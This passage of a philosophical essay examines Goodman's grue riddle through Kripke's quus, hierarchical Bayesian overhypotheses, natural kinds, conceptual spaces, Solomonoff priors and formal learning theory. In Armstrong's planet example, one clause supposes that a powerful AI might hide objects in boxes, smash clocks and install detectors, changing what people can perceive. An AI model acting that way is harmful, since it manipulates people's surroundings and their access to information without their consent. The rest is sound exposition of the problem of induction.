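Dorst argues that the theory has a problem even as a description. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so we need to know which class people have been projecting when they used the word "green". But everything the dealer has so far correctly called "green" is also grue, so her past uses of the word fit the hypothesis that it has always stood for the class of grue things. The word's record therefore doesn't settle which class is entrenched.

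Dorst connects this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has done before fits both addition and quus. If she explains that adding means combining two heaps of marbles and counting the result, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

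Dorst concludes that if we share Goodman's reasons for rejecting other solutions, facts about entrenchment are no easier to reach than facts about which classes matter to nature. Dorst leaves open whether we should share those reasons. Most people will be more confident that "green" means green than they are in any argument to the contrary. If they are right, something besides the list of past uses must fix what the word means, and whatever does so might also help explain why "green" is the better predicate to project.

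### Learning an overhypothesis

Goodman also saw that experience with some classes can change how far people should project from others. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a large stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag in the stack. By itself, one marble is little evidence about the rest, but after the earlier bags it strongly supports "All marbles in this bag are black". The earlier bags make the difference by supporting a broader claim, "Every bag in the stack is uniform in colour", which Goodman calls an overhypothesis. Its predicates are parents of the ones in the narrower claim. For example, "uniform in colour" is a parent of "black" because it is true of the class of black things.

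Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this into a statistical model of learning. They use "overhypothesis" more loosely, for any abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses are available at the next level down. A Bayesian model starts with a prior and revises it as evidence comes in, and a hierarchical one does this at several levels at once. At the lower level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. At the level above, β is the proportion of black across the whole stack, and α measures how mixed the bags are. If α is near 0, almost every bag is close to a single colour, while if α is large, each bag has roughly the same mixture as the stack.

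For given values of α and β, one black marble from a new bag leads to this expected proportion of black marbles in that bag:

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

Before any bags are observed, the model's expected values are about 1 for α and about 1/2 for β, so the formula gives 1.5/2, or 0.75. After data equivalent to twenty marbles from each of twenty bags, ten all black and ten all white, the model's estimate of α was very small, and one black marble from a new bag gave an expected proportion of black marbles of 0.99. (A value of α = 0.02 yields that figure.) A simpler model with α and β fixed at their starting values still gave 0.75, because data from the old bags could not affect its prediction for the new one.

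Mixed bags have the opposite effect. When the twenty bags ranged from 10% to 40% black, the model inferred a large α and a β of about 1/4. If α were 10, for instance, a single black marble would raise the expected proportion of black marbles only from 25% to about 32%.

People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

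The number of bags matters as well as the number of marbles. Given 64 marbles from single-coloured bags, the model became most confident that bags are uniform when the sample contained two marbles from each of 32 bags. Thirty-two marbles from each of two bags provided a lot of information about those two bags but little about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags provided no information about uniformity, because there was no second marble from the same bag for comparison.

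### Children and the shapes of things

By about age two, children who hear a new name for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Kemp and colleagues compare their model with a 2002 experiment in which Linda Smith and colleagues taught the bias to children too young to show it normally.

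The children were seventeen months old when training began. Over eight weeks, they played with two objects from each of four invented categories while an experimenter called the objects by names such as "zup". Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The experimenters then showed each child an object and asked for another of the same kind. The child could choose among three objects, one matching the example in shape, one in texture and one in colour, so a child who guessed would pick the shape match about 33% of the time.

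| Test | Shape chosen, original experiment | Shape chosen, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Example from a category used in training | 88% | 66% |
| Example from a new category | 70% | 65% |

The new categories are the important test because the children could not rely on what they remembered about zups. They had apparently learned that shape is a good guide to object categories in general. Nineteen-month-olds do not normally pass this test without training. The trained children also learned significantly more object names outside the laboratory during those weeks. The model reproduces the main pattern, a preference for shape in both tests that is slightly stronger for the familiar categories.

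The model does not reproduce every result. Other children had the same training without the names, hearing only phrases like "here is one, here is another". They chose by shape within the training categories but not in new ones. The model predicts that they would do as well as the children who heard names, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Perhaps they didn't understand this, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps names have a special role that the model leaves out. The second possibility would fit Goodman's view, since people pass on entrenched classes largely through words, and a machine might learn them from human text in the same way.

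Children may also be readier to learn some preferences than others. In a related 2002 study, Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of children to extend names by shape and another to extend them by material. Only the first group learned to do so. More training might have worked for the second, but the result gives some reason to doubt that children start out neutral between shape and material.

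### What the learner has to start with

So experience can change which predicates a learner prefers to project. But the researchers give the model its dimensions (colour, shape, texture and size), and it can recognise an unfamiliar shape as a new value of shape. The model learns only which of these dimensions to rely on.

Suppose the marbles are green and blue, and someone opens all twenty bags before t. Given each marble's colour, the model learns that bags are uniform in colour. After one green marble from a new bag, it predicts that 99% of that bag is green. Describing the same marbles as grue and bleen leaves the numbers unchanged, so the model learns that bags are uniform in this respect too, and after one grue marble it predicts that 99% of the bag is grue. For any marble in the bag first observed after t, that is a prediction of blue. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer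 either description, as expected from Titelbaum's theorem.

A longer history would help, up to a point. If the date in "grue" were January 1, 2000, people who had drawn marbles from the same bags before and after that day would have found that a bag of green marbles was not uniformly grue. A learner with enough levels could try many such predicates, see each one fail at its date, and come to distrust all predicates of this kind, including the one whose date is 2030. A sensible person probably regards "grue" in much the same way.

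But the learner must first group the 2030 predicate with the failed ones, because they are all built the same way. It could instead group the predicate with "green", which has agreed with it in every case so far. Choosing between these groupings is another problem of the same kind, one level up. Kemp and colleagues accept that any account of induction needs some initial knowledge, and in their model the researchers must supply the top-level prior. They hope to make that prior simple enough to be unobjectionable. But a learner that began with grue and bleen could have a prior of the same mathematical form.

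## Is "green" privileged because it matches a real division in nature?

If experience cannot give a learner its first preferences among predicates, perhaps the world explains why some preferences are better than others. On this view, green things belong together in a way that grue things do not, and people project "green" because they are equipped to notice the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it groups things by how nature is organised rather than by what people do or care about. The chemical elements are the usual example. Two samples of pure copper have the same density, melting point, conductivity and many other properties, whoever is looking at them. It is less clear that green things form a kind in this sense.

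### Quine on similarity

W. V. Quine gave the best-known answer of this sort in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), which discusses grue together with an older puzzle of Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second sentence, so it seems to confirm that all ravens are black, which is hard to believe. Quine argued in response to both puzzles that instances confirm a generalisation only if its predicates are projectible, and that projectible predicates are true of kinds. In his view, neither non-black things nor grue things form a kind.

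Quine explained kinds by similarity. Two green emeralds, he said, resemble each other more than a green emerald and a blue one do, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. He tried to define a kind in these terms and could not. On one definition he considered, a set is a kind if its members resemble one another more than they all resemble any single thing outside it. Goodman had already found a counterexample, the set of everything that has at least two of the properties red, round and wooden. Nobody would call this set a kind, but it passes the test because any two members share at least one of these properties, while anything outside the set has at most one of them and so shares none with some member.

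Quine still thought that people and other animals have a sense of similarity, and that some of it must be innate. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, the animal will later respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some prior sense of similarity, the animal could learn nothing from the reward, because every new shape would seem equally similar to the red circle.

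Quine used natural selection to explain why an inherited human standard of similarity should suit emeralds, which people did not make. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". On his account, ancestors whose sense of similarity led them to better predictions left more descendants.

Natural selection favours useful habits of mind, and these may often produce errors. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie observed in 1993 that a hiker does better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. This is a fairly mild difficulty for Quine, since a hiker who often mistakes boulders for bears still has to group bears together.

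The date in "grue" is a bigger difficulty. Suppose some early humans had projected "grue", with t on January 1, 2030. They would have picked the same fruit and avoided the same snakes as neighbours who projected "green", and they would have left as many descendants. Selection removes creatures whose concepts have already led to false predictions, but "grue" would not do so until 2030. Quine could reply that we know roughly how genes build eyes that respond to wavelength, but not how they could build a brain that keeps track of what people observed before 2030 and sorts things first observed later differently.

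This is convincing as biology, but it rests on earlier inductions, as the dealer's knowledge of gems does. Quine knew he was using inductive science to explain why induction succeeds, and he did not mind, because he thought philosophy had no firmer position than science from which to judge it. His account explains well why people project "green", but someone who seriously doubted whether to project it would doubt the biology too.

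### Outgrowing colour

Quine did not think that green matches a real division in nature. "Color is king in our innate quality space," he wrote, "but undistinguished in cosmic circles" (discussed in Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*, 2013). *Simple Colours* (2009) suggests that most philosophers would accept at least the second half of that remark. Surfaces that reflect very different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same green. The same light can also look different in different surroundings. In one pair of pictures, for example, identical grey patches look blue in one scene and yellow in the other. A creature with different receptors, or a neural network that detects patterns people cannot see, might sort the same objects differently.

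Quine expected people to leave the innate standard of similarity behind. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he describes how an animal sense of similarity develops into standards that depend on scientific theory. In the theoretical sense, things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". Chemists could compare samples by their molecules, and biologists could compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Khalidi illustrates the biological comparison by counting alleles, the variant forms of genes. One organism is genetically more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more alleles with the second. Anyone can count shared alleles without relying on a general sense of similarity.

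Quine therefore thought that mature sciences would stop needing the notions of similarity and kind. Khalidi replies that the classes scientists ended up with would still support predictions and explanations, and so would deserve to be called natural kinds. This seems right, though the disagreement is partly about what to call these classes.

Khalidi's examples also show how scientists correct a classification. The Swedish botanist Linnaeus sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. John Stuart Mill objected that plants with the same numbers had little else in common. Biologists first used "vertebrate" for animals with a spinal column. They later defined the group by common descent, so it now includes some animals without vertebrae.

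The dealer can argue similarly. An emerald is a crystal of the mineral beryl with traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb much of the red and violet light and let green through. So she can predict the colour of the next emerald from what emeralds are made of and how human eyes respond to light. It can be sensible to project "green" of emeralds even if a complete physics would not mention it. The objection that colour depends on the perceiver therefore counts against treating greenness as basic, but it doesn't show that "grue" is as good a predicate to project as "green".

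### Lewis's natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis gave the boldest version of this view in a 1983 paper. He held that any set of actual and possible things corresponds to a property, so grueness exists just as much as greenness, but that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share a perfectly natural property really resemble each other, and together these properties are enough to describe the world completely. Physicists try to discover them, and mass and electric charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

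Greenness is a long way down this scale, but grueness is further down. A definition of "grue" in the language of physics would have to cover green, blue and being observed before t. Mr. Grue can still use "grue" as an undefined word, but this no longer helps him, because Lewis measures definitions from properties like mass and charge, whatever words a speaker starts with. Lewis also rejected what he called a "psychologistic theory of naturalness", on which some properties are more natural than others because people's thoughts happen to involve them.

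Natural properties affect induction through the prior. On Lewis's view, a reasonable person starts out more inclined to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, and so concludes that they are all green after observing green ones. By Titelbaum's theorem, any objective standard of support must favour some properties over others, as this prior does.

Lewis used the same idea to explain what people mean. If two interpretations fit everything the dealer has said and done, the better one is that she has beliefs about greenness rather than grueness. That would answer Dorst's question about which class people have been projecting when they used the word "green". But Lewis simply builds the preference for natural properties into what it is to be reasonable. That doesn't explain why predictions in natural terms should come true.

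### Kinds held together by a mechanism

The American philosopher Richard Boyd supplied part of such an account. Many of the kinds that biologists use have no neat definition in basic physics or anywhere else. Dogs typically have four legs, fur and a bark, but a three-legged dog is still a dog. Boyd held that such a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For dogs, the mechanisms are common descent and interbreeding. No single property is necessary for membership, and we should expect borderline cases.

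Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, extends his theory to social kinds that matter in explanation or induction. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that electrons are a natural kind but not a cluster of this sort, so Boyd's theory probably describes only some natural kinds.

If a mechanism ties several properties together, someone who finds some of them in a new case has reason to expect the rest. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that inductive inference can work only if something in nature ties properties together in this way. The chemistry of beryl ties being an emerald to being green. Nobody knows of a mechanism that ties a stone's colour to the date someone first observes it, or emeralds found before t to roses found later.

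Most scientists would probably give this reason for ignoring "grue", and it is a good one. But the dealer knows about the mechanism only from tests on stones observed before t, so this reason also depends on earlier inductions.

Learning only that natural kinds exist would not help her. Suppose an infallible adviser told her that exactly one of greenness and grueness marks a real division in nature. All her emeralds have both properties, so without some prior preference she could not tell from them which one the adviser meant.

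Kornblith answers that predictions made with the categories of the mature sciences have come true so often that it would be a miracle if those categories did not match real kinds at least roughly. This argument works against categories like Linnaeus's, which gave botanists little to predict, but not against "grue", because predictions about emeralds made with "grue" would so far have come true just as often as those made with "green". If Lewis is right, one of the two predictions is still the reasonable one, but the dealer cannot tell which from her evidence.

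### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that natural properties can help explain human induction only if people are able to grasp them. He thinks earlier philosophers made the riddle insoluble by starting from a language, where one predicate is logically as good as another. In a 1990 paper he proposed starting instead from how people represent qualities before putting them into words.

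Gärdenfors represents qualities geometrically, in what he calls a conceptual space. Hernández Conde describes the framework in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. The dimensions are ways in which objects can differ, points stand for objects, regions stand for concepts, and things further apart are less similar. The space for colour has three dimensions: brightness, saturation, and hue, which runs in a circle. Researchers can construct such a space by placing colours close together when people judge them to be similar.

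Gärdenfors proposes that a property is natural only if it corresponds to a convex region, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, since a straight line between its tips passes outside it. Green passes the test because any shade between two greens is also green. Gärdenfors does not offer convexity as a sufficient condition. The non-black colours, for instance, may form a convex region if black is a cap at one end of the colour space, but Quine denied that non-black things form a kind.

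"Grue" does not correspond to a region of colour space at all, because the colour of a stone does not settle whether it is grue. And the grue things that people have observed so far all lie in the green region, which is convex. To make "grue" fail the test, one has to add time as a dimension. For Goodman's definition, this must be the date on which someone first observed the thing. (Gärdenfors used the colour-changing version, but the argument is similar.)

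To apply the test on a simplified scale, let hue be a number, with green from 4 to 6 and blue from just above 6 to 8, and let t be January 1, 2030. A stone of hue 4.5 first observed in 2029 is green, and so grue. A stone of hue 6.5 first observed in 2035 is blue, and so also grue. The point halfway between them is a stone of hue 5.5 first observed in 2032. It is green and nobody observed it before t, so it is bleen, not grue. The grue region is therefore not convex. The green region is convex because it is a straight band from 4 to 6 across all dates.

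Mr. Grue would choose different axes. He keeps the date but replaces hue with "swapped hue", which equals ordinary hue for things observed before t and 12 minus ordinary hue for everything else. The blue stone from 2035 now has the value 12 − 6.5 = 5.5. Apart from the exact boundary between the colours, grue things fill the band from 4 to 6 at every date, and the green region has a step at t. "Green" now fails the midpoint test. A green stone from 2029 may have the value 4.5 and a green stone from 2035 the value 6.5, but the point halfway between them, 5.5 in 2032, represents a blue stone.

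| Dimensions of the space | "Green" | "Grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Hue only | convex | not a region |
| Hue and date first observed | convex | not convex |
| Swapped hue and date first observed | not convex | convex |

So whether a property counts as natural depends on the space, and choosing the space may already settle the answer. Gärdenfors acknowledged that anyone could pick a space that made her favourite properties natural, and he called the choice between competing spaces a "metaproblem" of induction.

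He replies that people do not pick their spaces. A psychologist recovers the dimensions from people's similarity judgements, which evolution and experience have fitted to the environment. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, go further and propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. This may well explain why people do not use concepts made of scattered patches of colour. But a space can be well designed for every task its owner has faced so far and still have its axes swapped at a future date, so Gärdenfors has the same problem with selection as Quine.

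Convexity itself also poses difficulties. Mormann argues that it is ill-defined and unstable for many colour spaces, beginning with the simple circle of hues. There are two routes round the circle between any two hues, and for opposite hues the routes are equally long, so it is unclear which hues lie between them. This matters less for a narrow region like green than for a wide one.

Scorzato applies convexity only to the error ranges of direct measurements and thinks it is both too strong and too weak as a general test of projectibility. It is too strong because physicists rely on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and the choice of a distance for these quantities is too arbitrary to be useful. It is too weak because a theory can use only convex properties and still be implausible, such as when it consists of a crude rule and a long list of exceptions.

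The second complaint applies directly to emeralds. "Emeralds observed before t are green, and all others are blue" uses only predicates that pass the test on ordinary axes, yet it makes the same prediction as "all emeralds are grue". Gärdenfors could answer that no emerald seen so far is an instance of the second half, so nothing supports it. That is sensible, but it relies on an extra rule about how evidence supports the parts of a hypothesis, and that rule doesn't follow from convexity.

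### A planet with green and blue suns

So far the argument has assumed that "grue" is unnatural if anything is. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, asks whether it would be unnatural everywhere. He imagines a planet with one large blue sun and several smaller green ones. Some green suns are always in the sky, while the blue sun rises and sets on a regular schedule. Emeralds there look green at all times and sapphires look blue. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun joins them, and the inhabitants call them "grue". (No real star looks green, but the example doesn't need one.)

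For these people, "grue" is a short and useful word for a real property. Diamonds reflect both green and blue light, and people on Earth would call them white. The inhabitants can identify some grue things, such as diamonds, by their hardness, without looking at the colour or the sky. They find "bleen" ridiculous. On a second planet, with one large green sun and many small blue ones, people find "bleen" natural instead.

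Armstrong's other example is energy, which adds together a term for an object's height, one for the square of its speed, one for its temperature, and several more for its composition, shape and mass. This sum sounds as gerrymandered as anything of Goodman's, but physicists need it because the total energy of an isolated system stays the same while the separate terms change. Armstrong adds that a rival quantity using the inverse cube of the height would be useless, except in a universe with five dimensions of space. A messy definition is therefore weak evidence that a predicate is unnatural.

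Armstrong suggests that "green" is natural on Earth because people can learn about colour and time separately. Someone in a lit basement can see that a thing is green without knowing the hour, and someone with a clock can learn the hour without seeing any colour. People almost never find out that a thing is "currently grue" without learning both. This is close to Swinburne's test, but Armstrong treats it as a fact about an environment, which could change if someone, perhaps a powerful AI, hid everything in boxes, smashed the clocks and installed detectors that reported only whether a thing was currently bleen.

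Armstrong concludes that categories are natural relative to a universe. His examples of planets support only the more modest claim that surroundings affect which properties people notice and find worth naming. He says himself that the same physics holds on Earth and on the planet, and that the inhabitants' "grue" and our "white" are the same at the microscopic level.

Their "grue" is also a different predicate from Goodman's, though both group things that look green in one condition with things that look blue in another, and both sound artificial to someone who starts from "green" and "blue". The blue sun keeps rising, so the inhabitants have watched the same diamonds in both conditions many times and have good inductive evidence that a diamond will turn blue at the next sunrise. Goodman's "grue" doesn't require any stone to change, and depends instead on whether the stone was first observed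 before a time t, which comes only once and is still in the future.

The inhabitants could state Goodman's riddle in their own words. Every diamond they have observed is grue, but every one also fits a predicate that applies to things observed before t if they are grue and to all other things if they are bleen.

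## Is "all emeralds are green" the simpler or more probable hypothesis?

A common first reaction to the riddle is that "all emeralds are grue" is needlessly complicated, because it brings in a date and a second colour that no observation requires. This reaction relies on Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and does not depend on whether green things form a natural kind. Goodman's answer is that Mr. Grue finds "all emeralds are grue" simple and "all emeralds are green" complicated. Computer scientists have a precise measure of simplicity, which we can use to assess this answer.

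### Description length

The description length of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest text that states it in a given description language, which consists of basic terms and rules for combining them. Computer scientists count the length in bits (zeros and ones) and usually use a programming language as the description language. Suppose the dealer examines one new emerald a day and records 0 if it is green and 1 if it is blue. "All emeralds are green" then corresponds to a program that prints 0 forever, and "all emeralds are grue" to a program that prints 0 until t and 1 from then on.

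The grue program is longer because it has to specify t. Naming one day in a century of about 36,500 days takes about 15 bits, since 15 yes-or-no choices distinguish 32,768 cases. The program also needs a few bits for the instruction to switch. Some dates, such as the first day, take fewer bits to name, but most do not.

Mr. Grue records 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. In his records, the program that prints 0 forever represents "all emeralds are grue," and the program that switches at t represents "all emeralds are green." These are the dealer's two programs with their meanings swapped, so "all emeralds are green" is now the longer hypothesis, by exactly as many bits as it was the shorter one for the dealer. No observation before t reduces the difference, because both hypotheses fit every stone without correction.

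A theorem does limit how much the choice of language can matter. A programming language is universal if it can express every computation that any other programming language can. For any two universal languages P and Q, let K_P(x) and K_Q(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print the sequence x. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that

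|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter written in P, which is a program that runs any Q program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest Q program for x gives a P program for x, so K_P(x) exceeds K_Q(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. Likewise, K_Q(x) exceeds K_P(x) by at most the length of an interpreter for P written in Q. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

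An interpreter can translate between the dealer's records and Mr. Grue's just by exchanging the digits from t onwards. That takes the 15 bits for the date and a short instruction, which is roughly the difference in length between the two hypotheses. The theorem therefore allows either hypothesis to be the shorter one. "All emeralds are green" could be a million bits longer in another language than in ours only if the interpreter were also that long, but the riddle requires a difference of only a few dozen bits.

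### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, turned description length into a prior. Imagine giving a universal computer a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a sequence x is the total for all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

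The probability that a given digit comes next is the prior probability of the record with that digit added, divided by the prior probability of the record alone. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a program 15 bits longer than another contributes about 1/33,000 as much.

Solomonoff's method resembles a mathematical form of Occam's razor, and it favours "all emeralds are green" on a computer whose programs are written in terms like ours. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different universal machines yield different priors. Unless we have a principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine to a "gruesome" one, the method gives us no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue as an unsolved problem on similar grounds.

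Given any universal machine U, we can construct a grue-like machine V that runs the same programs but swaps 0 and 1 in the output from position N + 1 onwards. A result in Müller's *Law without law* (2019) implies that V is also universal, since we can get any output from V by running a program that produces the swapped output on U. U and V assign the same probability to a record of N zeros, but the probability that U then assigns to another 0 is the probability that V assigns to a 1. If the dealer uses U and is almost certain that tomorrow's emerald will be green, someone who uses V is just as certain that it will be blue. Anyone who explains a neural network's predictions by a bias towards simple rules faces the same difficulty, because they still have to specify the language in which the rules are simple.

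### Large problems and long runs

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter when someone uses Occam's razor to predict the colour of emeralds, but argues that it matters less and less as learning problems grow. Let n be the number of bits needed to specify a single case, such as one photograph. Computer scientists mostly want to know how fast the number of bits needed to state the hardest hypothesis under consideration grows with n, for instance whether it grows exponentially. Replacing "green" with "grue" almost never changes the answer. At worst, every mention of green becomes a long phrase, which might multiply the hypothesis's length by ten or so. If the language allows definitions, one can define "green" once and reuse it, which adds only a constant.

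Some differences between languages matter more. Someone who had never learned about differential equations could make Newtonian predictions only by using a huge table of solutions, and might reasonably find Newton's theory as unwieldy as the ancient astronomers' epicycles. But the languages of green and grue can express all the same things, so Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect".

He is right about rates of growth, which are important in estimating how many examples a learner needs. But the emerald problem also arises inside large theories. Suppose a theory of minerals takes a million bits, and a rival is identical except that it says emeralds first observed after t are blue. The rival is a few dozen bits longer, which is a negligible fraction of the total, but in Solomonoff's prior the odds between two programs depend only on the number of bits by which their lengths differ. The odds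 are therefore about the same as for the bare emerald hypotheses, and a gruesome machine would reverse them in the same way.

Aaronson also compares "grue" to a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. He says any normal programmer would switch languages, or define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F, which seems right. But F is inconvenient from the start, whereas Mr. Grue has so far had no trouble describing the emeralds he has seen. If his vocabulary becomes awkward for new ones, that will happen only after t.

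Müller uses Solomonoff's prior in a theory of physics, where it gives the chances of what an observer will see next, and asks whether regularities will persist. A computable test is a program that answers yes or no about the observer's record so far. His theorem applies to any such test that a record can always go on passing. If the record has passed every day for n days, the probability that it will pass the next day approaches 1 as n grows, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

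He then applies the theorem to a version of grue. In terms of emeralds, the record passes test f on a given day if the latest emerald is green. It passes test f′ under the same condition through day N, but after that only if the latest emerald is blue. After N green emeralds, the record has passed both tests every day, and the theorem applies to both. On day N + 1, the record can pass only one.

This is not a contradiction, because the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. Suppose the shortest program that prints 0 (green) forever takes 40 bits on some machine. The prior probability of a run of zeros of any length is then at least 2^(−40). Each time the prior gives blue at least an even chance and the emerald turns out green, the probability of the run falls by at least half, so this can happen on at most forty days. The calculation does not identify those days, and tomorrow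 could be one of them.

Müller expects green to be the more probable colour on day N + 1, because f is the simpler test and the prior favours simpler regularities. His argument works if one fixes the machine first and then chooses a very large N that takes many bits to specify. Most values of N do, because a machine can have short descriptions for only a few dates. If one fixes N first, however, it is easy to build a machine like V, on which f′ is the simpler test. Müller counts a result as a prediction of his theory only if it holds on every universal machine, and he thinks there is no principled way to choose one machine. By that standard, the theory does not predict the colour of the next emerald.

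### Priors and evidence

Perhaps the dealer should ask which hypothesis is more probable, without first asking which is simpler. Bayes' theorem describes how evidence E changes the odds between two hypotheses:

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = [P(E | green) / P(E | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)]

Here "green" and "grue" stand for the two hypotheses about all emeralds, and E is the report that every emerald examined before t was green. E has probability 1 under each hypothesis, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. Green emeralds count against "all emeralds are red", so they can make both hypotheses more probable. But until t, the dealer will keep whatever odds she started with between green and grue, whether even or a thousand to one in favor of green.

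Considering only one date may seem unfair, so suppose the dealer gives "all emeralds are green" a prior of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among 36,500 hypotheses. According to each, emeralds first observed before a certain day are green and all later ones are blue, with a different day for each hypothesis. Each has a prior of 1 in 73,000, so "all emeralds are green" is 36,500 times as probable as any one of them. This is close to what description length would suggest, since that ratio corresponds to about 15 bits.

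If half the days pass without a switch, the evidence eliminates half of the switching hypotheses, which together had a prior of 0.25. The remaining switching hypotheses also had a combined prior of 0.25, and green had 0.5. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives green a probability of 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The probability of a switch tomorrow is (1/73,000)/0.75, or about 1 in 55,000.

The dealer is now more confident that all emeralds are green, and she is very confident that tomorrow's will be. Her confidence about tomorrow comes from the prior, because her observations have not made "all emeralds are green" more probable relative to any surviving rival. It is still 36,500 times as probable as a switch tomorrow, as it was before she saw any stones. The chance of a switch tomorrow has actually risen, from 1 in 73,000 to 1 in 54,750, because fewer dates now share the probability.

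Mr. Grue can use the same method. He gives 0.5 to "all emeralds are grue" and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the days on which newly found emeralds might change from grue to bleen. Suppose t is tomorrow, day 18,251. One of his switching hypotheses puts the change on that day, and emeralds that are grue before t and bleen from t on are green throughout.

| | Dealer | Mr. Grue |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for "all emeralds are green" | 1/2 | 1/73,000 |
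| Prior for "all emeralds are grue" | 1/73,000 | 1/2 |
| "All emeralds are green", after 18,250 green days | 2/3 | 1/54,750 |
| "All emeralds are grue", after the same days | 1/54,750 | 2/3 |
| Probability that tomorrow's emerald is green | 54,749/54,750 | 1/54,750 |

Both of them are modest in that they give half of the prior to the possibility that their favoured pattern will break, and treat all the dates alike. But the dealer's prior already favours the green vocabulary, because it assigns half the probability to the single possibility of staying green and divides the rest among departures from green.

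A prior that favoured neither vocabulary would be of little use to her. Besides Mr. Grue, for any set of days there could be a speaker who swaps "green" and "blue" for stones first observed on those days. To treat all these vocabularies alike, a prior has to give every sequence of greens and blues the same probability. Tomorrow's emerald would then have an even chance of being green whatever colours had been observed before, as Titelbaum's theorem would lead us to expect.

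Another apparently neutral choice is to spread the prior evenly over the proportion of emeralds that are green, from none to all. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* describes the drawback that "all emeralds are green" then gets a prior of zero, which no number of green emeralds can raise. The prior still supports confident predictions about single stones. By Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, after n green emeralds the next is green with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after a thousand the probability is 1,001/1,002. But spreading the prior evenly over the proportion that are grue gives the same probability that the next emerald is grue, which after t means blue.

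### Random samples

The dealer might reply that these calculations leave out how she got her emeralds. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that projecting grue-like predicates is unreliable under conditions that are ideal for induction, where every possible sample of a given size is equally likely and things keep their intrinsic properties whichever of them are sampled. An intrinsic property depends only on how a thing and its parts are, not on its relations to other things.

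A stone is grue if it is green and in the sample, or blue and not in the sample. Suppose that 95% of a large population of emeralds are green and the rest are blue. A random sample of a few hundred will probably be about 95% green, and so about 95% grue. Projecting "green" gives roughly the right answer for the rest of the population, but projecting "grue" predicts that about 95% of the rest are blue, when only about 5% are. If 95% of the population is blue instead, about 5% of the sample is grue, so projecting "grue" predicts that only about 5% of the rest are blue, when about 95% are. Projecting "grue" does well only when the two colours are about equally common.

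This gives "green" a substantial advantage without requiring a list of approved predicates. Thorn and Schurz allow people to project very gerrymandered predicates if the conditions hold, though they find that natural ones are more reliable when samples are small. But in Goodman's example, assuming random sampling already amounts to rejecting the grue hypothesis. If that hypothesis were true, people would find all the green emeralds before any blue ones, which would be extremely unlikely in a random draw from a mixed population. The dealer's reasons for thinking that a stone's colour is unrelated to when it was found are again the chemical ones, which rest on earlier inductions.

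### Fewer changes of mind

Formal learning theory does without priors and instead studies which methods of forming beliefs will get an inquirer to the truth, and how efficiently. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, applies it to a version of the riddle in which an inquirer examines one emerald after another without end. Either all the emeralds are green, or they are green up to some date and blue from then on, and any switching date is possible.

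Schulte first asks that the inquirer's method be reliable, meaning that it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever that is. Someone who always expects the switch from green to blue to come next fails this test, because if all emeralds are green she will never conclude that they are. But a reliable method could still predict a switch for a million days, as long as it eventually stopped. So Schulte adds that no other reliable method should reach the truth at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. This rules out waiting without an opinion. Finally, he asks that the method minimize the maximum number of times the inquirer might have to change her mind.

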